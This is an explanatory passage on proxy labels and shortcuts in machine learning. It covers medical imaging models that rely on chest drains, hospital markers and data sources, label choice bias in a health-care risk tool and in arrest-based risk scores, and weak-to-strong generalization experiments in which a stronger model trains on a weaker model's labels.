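In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on a standard neural network trained on ChestX-ray14. *Hidden stratification* means that a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, and then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed one.

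The researchers scored the network by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), not the precision-recall curve used for relation extraction. This AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

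The network's use of drains may not account for the whole gap. In Oakden-Rayner's audit, only 60% of the pneumothorax labels on images without drains were correct. Suppose the network gave the other 40% the same scores as ordinary negative images. Its AUC on them would be 0.5, and an AUC of 0.95 on the true cases would then produce

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

This assumption is extreme, because mislabelled images probably look more like a pneumothorax than most negative images do. The 60% also comes from very few images. But the example shows that wrong test labels can produce results that look like those of a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues themselves said that more accurate labels were one reason to expect higher scores on images with drains.

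Later work supports the shortcut explanation. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that classifiers scored higher on patients with drains in both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. One classifier had an AUC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why models detect pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other. The difference between men and women was significant on a CheXpert test set with the natural distribution of drains, but not when the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes. Balancing the drains should not have removed a gap caused only by anatomy or wrong labels.

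### Pneumonia models that recognise the hospital

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) tested whether pneumonia models work outside the hospitals that supplied their training images. The X-rays came from the NIH (112,120), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396) and a network of hospitals in Indiana (3,807). Pneumonia labels were more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The table gives the models' AUCs on images not used in training.

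| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but within each hospital it did no better than a model trained only on that hospital's images. The high score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. About nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so ranking images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, gives an AUC of 0.861.

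A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Cropping these out would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from each of nearly three quarters of the image regions.

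The model trained on both sources had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so the first table does not show that learning to recognize the hospital made the model worse at finding pneumonia. To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

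| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the label, the model scored higher on images from the same hospitals and lower on images from Indiana. The message classifier in the first section had the same problem with order numbers. The Indiana images include only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each Indiana score is uncertain, but the model scored lower there with all four unbalanced sets than with the balanced one.

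Training on X-rays from a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers only noticed this when they looked at the images.

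### COVID-19 models trained on mismatched sources

In 2020, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 using positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The COVID-19 cases in their first dataset came from a collection of 408 images, drawn largely from scientific publications, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

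In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used a second dataset that was meant to be fairer, because its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region of Spain. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the images dated from different periods. The researchers trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The models had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset. On the dataset they had not been trained on, the AUCs were only 0.76 for models trained on one dataset and 0.70 for those trained on the other, so the models lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

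Maps of the pixels that most affected the predictions often highlighted left and right markers, image edges and shoulders. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the probability more.

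Wrong labels could also have explained the gap between internal and external scores. Some patients who test positive have no visible signs of the disease, and images chosen for publication are more likely to show such signs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap persisted, which makes the shortcuts a better explanation than the labels.

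### Different repairs for wrong labels and shortcuts

Most of the emphysema labels are wrong and need correcting. A program that recognises the phrase "subcutaneous emphysema" would correct many of them, and a language model that reads the whole report might do so without a special rule. Neither can recover findings that the radiologist left out of the report, so someone has to look at the images to label those.

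Labels made directly from images can also have systematic errors. For MURA, a Stanford dataset of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays, radiologists marked each case normal or abnormal during their ordinary work. Oakden-Rayner found that they marked 92% of the cases with fractures as abnormal but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Many apparently took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age, so a clearer definition of the term would have helped more than better text processing. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease.

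Whether the pneumothorax images with drains are mislabelled depends on the intended concept. If the designers want to know whether a patient has the condition, treated or not, most of these labels are correct and a second check would change little. The dataset has too few untreated patients, much as TACRED had correct labels but lacked the examples that would have exposed its shortcut. Adding untreated cases or giving the existing ones more weight would address this. If the designers want to know whether an image shows air around the lung, many of the drain images are mislabelled, and correcting them would also weaken the link between the drain and the label.

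In the pneumonia data, Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its images were portable scans of inpatients. Its labelling program also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, which the other two sources did less readily. A common labelling rule would remove the part of the difference in pneumonia rates that comes from labelling. Correcting for the rest requires balancing the hospitals, as in the training set with 5% pneumonia at each.

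Reweighting cannot fix the first COVID-19 dataset, because ChestX-ray14 contains no positive images to reweight. Methods that train a model to ignore where an image came from cannot fix it either, because the source determines the label in such data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

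### Testing subgroups

To audit a model by subgroup, researchers can list the groups that matter clinically, have a radiologist label them in the test set, and score the model on each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. A list can only include groups someone has thought of, so they also recommend reviewing a model's errors for patterns, which is how they found the problem with drains. Software can also search for groups on which a model does poorly, but a person still has to interpret the results.

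*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) describes subgroup results as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But most datasets lack the labels needed to produce those results. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a classifier on a small labelled subset of CheXpert to identify which of the remaining images contain drains. The classifier had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the study used only its most confident predictions, which are themselves proxy labels.

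In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) evaluated a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, with drains as a separate finding. Three chest radiologists labelled the 2,557 test cases. The system's AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and it was not meaningfully worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients without drains.

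Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels, and note that the system's largest drop in performance was for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup without a label in training. This is weak evidence, because pneumothorax is also harder to see in those patients. An extra label for drains does not change which pneumothorax prediction minimises the training loss, so a model could learn to detect drains and still use them as a shortcut. Testing whether the drain labels helped would require training a second version of the system on the same images without them. The company that sells the system ran the study, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

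### Testing at other hospitals

*External validation* tests a model on data from institutions that did not supply its training data. It exposes shortcuts specific to a hospital or dataset. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three COVID-19 models on COVIDx, a public dataset assembled from several sources. All had AUCs above 0.93, but their performance fell steeply on outside images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that image sharpness and contrast alone could help separate the positive and negative images in COVIDx. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

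Other COVID-19 models had lower internal scores than the COVIDx models, but their scores fell less on new data. Choosing a model by internal score would therefore have favored the COVIDx models. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the hospital system that supplied the model's training data, and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (2021) followed another model in live use across 12 US hospitals, where its AUC was about 0.70.

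Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and labelling rules as well as in their shortcuts, so a lower score on another hospital's images does not identify the cause. *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (2021) therefore tested pneumothorax models from three US hospitals on each other's images and examined possible causes of the performance gaps, such as age, the angle of the X-ray and other diseases. Collecting more images may not help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends checking datasets for shortcuts before training, and names them as a major reason so few COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use.

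A good score on images from new hospitals can also be misleading, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in such images. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both the old and the new hospital, a model can use sex as a shortcut and still score well on the external test. Reliance on chest drains is even harder to detect this way, since hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. An external test would have to score patients without drains separately.

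## Health-care costs and arrests as labels

A radiologist's report at least describes the image. Medical bills and arrest records are further from what model builders want to know, because they depend partly on what hospitals and the police did.

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

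The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them. The intended concept Y is the patient's need for care in the coming year, and the proxy label Ỹ is total medical spending in that year.

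### Equal costs and unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They compared Black and White patients with the same score.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the predicted year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
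| Cost in the predicted year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the tool was well *calibrated* for cost, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same average cost in both groups. It was not calibrated for health. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs at the same score, including more severe diabetes and systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher.

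The two findings are compatible because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. A comparison of average spending would have hidden this gap, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year versus $7,540) and were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2.

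In a simplified example, a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five then each cost $8,000 a year. A model that predicts cost perfectly must give them the same score, so predicting cost more accurately would not remove the bias.

Everyone in the study had insurance, but patients may still lack transport, time off work or childcare. Relations with doctors also affect how much care patients get. In one trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor. Access to care therefore affects spending without being part of need, which makes it one of the "ignored additional causes" that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

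To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better label might not produce the same increase, because the simulation uses patients' recorded health in the year the tool had to predict. It also replaces White patients only with Black ones, although some White patients below the cut-off were probably sicker than some above it.

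Doctors' decisions did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection at each score level would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%.

### Auditing against a second measure

This tool would have passed a check against its own label, even within each racial group. *Label choice bias* arises when the proxy label relates differently to the intended concept in different groups. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that no automatic check will reveal this bias, because someone first has to say what the model ought to predict.

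The playbook's audit requires only the scores and a second measure. For each group of patients, the auditor plots the average of the second measure at each score. If the lines differ, patients with the same score have different needs, on average, depending on their group.

The choice of measure depends on the decision it informs. Emergency departments sort arriving patients partly by how many resources a nurse expects them to use, and resource use varies with race and insurance. At one medical centre, researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses which serious conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for those conditions in the records. The existing sorting method detected these conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

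A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the record only if someone diagnoses it, so poor access to care can hide illness as well as reduce spending. The playbook notes that even blood pressure is available only for patients who attend appointments. If Black patients' illnesses are more often undiagnosed, the true gap in health is wider than the measured one. The researchers therefore recommend comparing scores with several measures. In the 2019 study, laboratory results supported the comparison based on chronic conditions, which would be hard to explain if differences in diagnosis had caused the whole gap.

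### Three labels for the same patients

To compare labels directly, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that were identical except for the label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of the models used race as an input. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's predictions, among people whose data was not used to train the models.

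| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three selected patients who accounted for a disproportionate share of every outcome. Any of them would look reasonable by ordinary measures of accuracy. But the choice of label almost doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

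The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The programme is partly meant to save money, and the patients who will cost most may offer the largest savings. Cost is also well recorded and measured in a single unit, while health has many dimensions. Predicting cost was standard practice. A Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used tools judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models.

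This defence is weaker for total cost than for cost in general. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital. It increases spending on primary care and help at home, and does not reduce spending overall. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to what the programme could save. The model trained on total cost found fewer avoidable costs than the model trained on avoidable costs, and hardly more than the model trained on chronic conditions. Even a health system that cared only about savings would have had reason to change the label.

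None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Someone with six untreatable conditions may gain less than someone with two that a nurse could help to control, although health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Measuring benefit requires estimating what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme.

### Arrests and the harm from extra features

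Judges in the United States often consider a risk estimate when they decide whether to detain someone before trial. The intended concept is whether the person will commit another crime, but the tools that produce these estimates train on later arrests and convictions. Police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others. One study compared speeding tickets with drivers' speeds, estimated from mobile phone data, and found that enforcement varied between neighbourhoods even when drivers sped at the same rate.

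In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show that giving a model every available feature can make its predictions worse when the labels have systematic errors. A common reason for including every feature is that training will ignore those that don't help. In a hypothetical example, two equally large groups of people all have one previous arrest, but police catch most offenders where the first group lives and few where the second lives. A single arrest suggests more past offending in the second group, whose members are also more likely to reoffend in this example.

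| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reoffending | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that police arrest a reoffender | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of rearrest | 18% | 8% |
| Prediction of a model that knows the area | 18% | 8% |
| Prediction of a model that doesn't | 13% | 13% |

The model that uses area as an input predicts rearrest better, but it gives the higher score to the group that is less likely to reoffend. A court that used the score to detain half of these people would detain the wrong half. Area is a shortcut feature here, and the model without it cannot make this mistake.

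The formal result compares the squared errors of the two models. Let X be the features that both models receive and Z the extra feature. With enough data, the models predict E[Ỹ|X] and E[Ỹ|X,Z], the average proxy label given what they know. Let D be the change that Z makes to a prediction. The squared error on the true outcome then changes by

E[D²] − 2 E[Cov(D, Y | X)].

The first term is the average squared change in the predictions. It is never negative, and it equals the amount by which Z reduces the error on the proxy. The covariance shows whether the changes move predictions towards the truth among people with the same X. If it is zero or negative, adding Z makes predictions of the true outcome worse, unless Z changes no predictions.

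In the example, using the area moves each prediction by five percentage points, so E[D²] is 0.0025. The true rates differ from their average by five points in the opposite direction, so their covariance with D is −0.0025. Using the area therefore lowers the error on rearrest by 0.0025 but raises the error on reoffending by 0.0075.

For a single feature that enters the model linearly, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler test. Leaving the feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other features held fixed, its correlation with the truth is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the proxy. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the formula implies that a feature also worsens predictions if its slope for the truth has the same sign as its slope for the proxy but is less than half as large. For example, if living in a heavily policed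 area raised the chance of rearrest by ten percentage points and the chance of reoffending by four, a model trained on rearrests would predict reoffending with lower squared error without that feature, even though including it would correctly rank people in those areas as higher risk than people elsewhere.

If the proxy equals the truth plus independent noise, extra information generally helps, as the standard advice assumes. But people who have only the proxy can't calculate a feature's correlation with the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. The data included rearrests but not reoffending, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions about how offending varies with area. The model without the area ranked people better when those of the same age and with the same number of past arrests offended less in heavily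 policed areas. The model with the area did better when offending there was sufficiently higher. The arrest data alone could not show which assumption was right.

The health data do include a second measure, patients' later chronic conditions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy, to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, and the other had only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients. This suggests that past spending and demographics had acted as shortcut features, helping the larger model predict later spending beyond what patients' health explained.

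The result qualifies the playbook's claim that a model trained on a biased proxy will be biased regardless of its inputs. Removing race from the inputs had not prevented the bias, but removing a larger set of inputs reduced it.

Adding a feature can also compensate for a fault in the other inputs. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* studies a risk model that uses family history, which is reported less completely for Black participants. Without race as an input, the model underestimated their risk. Adding race improved its calibration and raised Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Whether to include a feature therefore depends on how the inputs and labels were produced.

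### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

A judge's or doctor's decision can change the outcome that later becomes a label, whereas matching a sentence to a database doesn't change what the sentence means. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five problems with proxy outcomes using a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect others.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
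| Measurement error | Police don't arrest everyone who reoffends |
| Intervention effects | Tutoring prevents a failure, so a student who needed it looks low-risk in the records |
| Selective labels | Rearrest before trial is observed only for people a judge released |
| Selection bias | Groups that judges rarely released are under-represented in the data |
| Confounding | A doctor acts on a test result that also predicts the outcome but is missing from the model's data |

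Measurement error can affect any proxy. The other four problems arise when the decision the model informs also affects the outcome. More accurate arrest records would therefore not show what detained people would have done if released.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the *oracle test*, in which designers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. A perfect predictor of cost would still give the same score to patients with different needs. They also recommend training a model on one outcome and testing it on several others that experts consider related to the intended concept, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with their three labels.

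*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) shows why one error rate may not be enough. It reanalyses cost as a proxy for need, separating patients in the care programme from those outside it.

| Patients | Low need but high cost | High need but low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

The first column gives the share of low-need patients whom the cost label wrongly counted as high-need, and the second gives the share of high-need patients it wrongly counted as low-need. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that enrolled patients are supervised more closely and so have higher bills than other patients with the same level of need. If a health system retrained its tool on these records, enrolment itself would make patients look needier.

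Their correction uses the relation between true and proxy probabilities from the first section, which gives P(Y=1|x) = (P(Ỹ=1|x) − β)/(1 − α − β) when the error rates α and β are known and constant. The method adjusts the training loss to achieve the same result, with separate error rates for treated and untreated people. It also reweights the people in each treatment group so that each group resembles the whole population.

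In tests on synthetic data, where the true outcomes were known, the average accuracy over five combinations of error rates was as follows.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proxy labels, no correction | 53% |
| Proxy labels, accounting for treatment | 65% |
| Both corrections, estimated error rates | 67% |
| Both corrections, known error rates | 74% |
| Clean labels for the outcome without treatment | 77% |

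Most of the benefit over accounting for treatment alone depended on knowing the error rates. Estimating them requires outside knowledge, such as how common the true outcome is, or a group of people who certainly have it. The method assumes the error rates are the same for everyone who received the same treatment. The cost label violates this assumption if it misses need more often in Black patients, as Obermeyer's results suggest. Guerdan and colleagues note that their approach could be combined with methods for error rates that vary between people.

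Corrections of this kind cannot supply an outcome that nobody observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in models that predict acute heart disease from electrical recordings of the heart. Doctors choose whom to test, so a model scored only on patients with a known result may perform differently on everyone else. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers patients in intensive care after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The paper uses ordinary measures for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' guesses for the others. Those guesses are also proxy labels, but they refer to the intended concept.

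### Relabelling in practice

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the tool's manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

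This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, since little else changed. But it is weaker evidence that the new tool identified need correctly, because the new label included health and the researchers measured success by chronic conditions. Laboratory results or later hospital stays would have been a more independent test.

Later work supports the choice of label but has mostly revisited the same example. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how hard the patterns in each group's data are to learn. They applied it to 1,024 patients, half of them Black, to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels. Among patients labelled high-risk by either kind of cost, the measure differed significantly between Black and White patients. With chronic conditions,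 the difference was not distinguishable from zero. The method could help a team screen labels with little data, but similar results across groups don't prove that a label tracks need.

Some health systems now predict outcomes closer to what they hope to prevent. UC Tech News' *Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team Wins the Silver AI Impact Award* describes a UCLA Health model that predicts which patients are at risk of preventable hospital admissions or emergency visits. UCLA Health launched the model in 2018 and has run a redesigned version monthly since July 2024. Its review council rated the model low-risk in October 2024, after the team checked for bias in subgroups. Such a check can detect label choice bias only if it includes a measure of need other than the training label.

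Some studies still check for bias by comparing predictions with the label itself. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a 2024 study of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, compared predicted with observed costs in each racial and ethnic group. The 2019 tool would have passed that test. The comparison suits a model meant to forecast spending, but it would not justify using the forecast to decide who needs care.

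Cost can also be the intended concept. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, adjusts its payments by the expected cost of each patient's care. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to predict one-year costs and evaluated it against those costs. Cost is not a proxy for illness here, but payments based on past spending could still perpetuate low spending on patients who had poor access to care.

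## A weaker model's answers as labels for a stronger one

With enough time and money, people can check most of the labels described so far. For example, a doctor can examine a patient whose bills were low. Checking labels becomes harder as models take on work that nobody can fully evaluate, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. People who label that work will sometimes be wrong and have no way to tell.

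Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by replacing human supervisors with a weaker model and training a stronger model on its answers. The intended concept Y is the correct answer, and the proxy label Ỹ is the weaker model's answer. The stronger model can learn either to do the task or to reproduce the weaker model's mistakes.

### Measuring what the student recovers

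For text tasks, the researchers split each labelled dataset in half. They trained a small language model, the *supervisor*, on the correct labels of the first half and had it label the second. They then trained a larger model, the *student*, on those labels. The *ceiling* is the score of a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

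A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. Students usually did better, which Burns and colleagues call *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

It is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if the student does as well as it would with correct labels. For example, in one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two networks that had learned from images without labels.

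| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 = 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 = 42% |

ViT-B/8 gained more accuracy from the same supervisor but has the lower PGR, because the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling was larger. PGR shows how much of a model's ability the weak labels left unused. For a team that only wants the most accurate model, accuracy is the better measure.

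### Results on text, chess and human preferences

The main experiments covered 22 text classification datasets, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model predicts which of several chatbot answers people prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
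| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Human preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

Training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students worse at chess puzzles than the same model without any puzzle training, which could already solve some of them.

The ceiling for the preference task also needs careful interpretation, because the "correct" labels are people's recorded choices, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of an answer. A PGR of 10% means that the student recovered little of what people prefer, but it doesn't measure how often those people chose the better answer.

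Two remedies helped on particular tasks. For chess, the researchers trained a chain of increasingly large models, each on the previous model's answers. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's answers. The chain helped only slightly on text tasks and not at all on preferences. For preferences, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had chosen. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

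### Copied errors and the early peak

If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student agrees with it on exactly 70% of questions. Agreement above 70% means the two models share some errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. Some shared errors may come from questions that are hard for both models, so this measure can overstate how much the student copies the supervisor.

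Larger students shared fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit those errors. The opposite happened with database labels, where BERT's stored facts helped it fit the errors in those labels.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Since it had not seen any example twice, it was learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual answers.

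On text tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with the supervisor's held-out labels peaked. True accuracy also peaked early in the models trained on hand-written rules. Burns and colleagues call using correct labels to decide when to stop "cheating", because their experiment is meant to represent a situation in which nobody has correct labels.

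### Letting the student disagree

Their most successful method for text adds the student's own opinion to the training target. In simplified form, the target for each example is

(1 − α) × (supervisor's probability) + α × (student's own answer, as 0 or 1).

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student, from its general training, gives it 0.8. The weight α starts at zero, so the target is 0.3 and training pushes the student towards "no". For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the student still leans towards "yes" by then, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which favours "yes" even though the supervisor favours "no".

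This *auxiliary confidence loss* resembles training on pseudolabels and could collapse in the same way, with the student giving every question the same answer. Burns and colleagues prevent this by counting the student's answer as "yes" for the half of each batch where it gives "yes" the highest probabilities. This works because their datasets have equal numbers of each answer, but it is hard to extend to tasks with many possible answers.

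With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss mainly reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched its training labels, so it had fitted the intended concept better than the proxy. The loss slightly worsened results for smaller students. It reinforces the student's own predictions, so it depends on those predictions being mostly correct.

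Labels that bias a model's answers can still improve its internal representations. On a subset of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues got 72% accuracy when they trained only a final linear layer on correct labels, and 82% when they trained the whole model on them. When they first trained the whole model on the weaker model's labels and then only a final layer on correct ones, accuracy was 78%. As with hand-written rules, a team that has some clean labels can train on them after the weak ones to correct the model's answers.

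### Errors the student finds hard to learn

As shown in the first section, a flexible model with unlimited data learns P(Ỹ=1|x). Here that probability describes the supervisor's behaviour, so PGR should be zero in the limit. A student can beat its supervisor only if something keeps it from fitting the supervisor's errors as well as it fits the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues attribute this to what the student already represents. The supervisor's correct answers follow the task, for which a strong model has useful features from its general training. The supervisor's wrong answers may follow quirks of a small network for which the student has no ready features. Such errors then act much like random label noise, which the student can average out.

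They tested this explanation by changing which labels were wrong while keeping the number of errors fixed. When they flipped labels at random, the student often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, it learned the errors much faster than those of a real supervisor. In another test, the supervisor used only a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce every answer exactly, and the student hardly improved on the supervisor.

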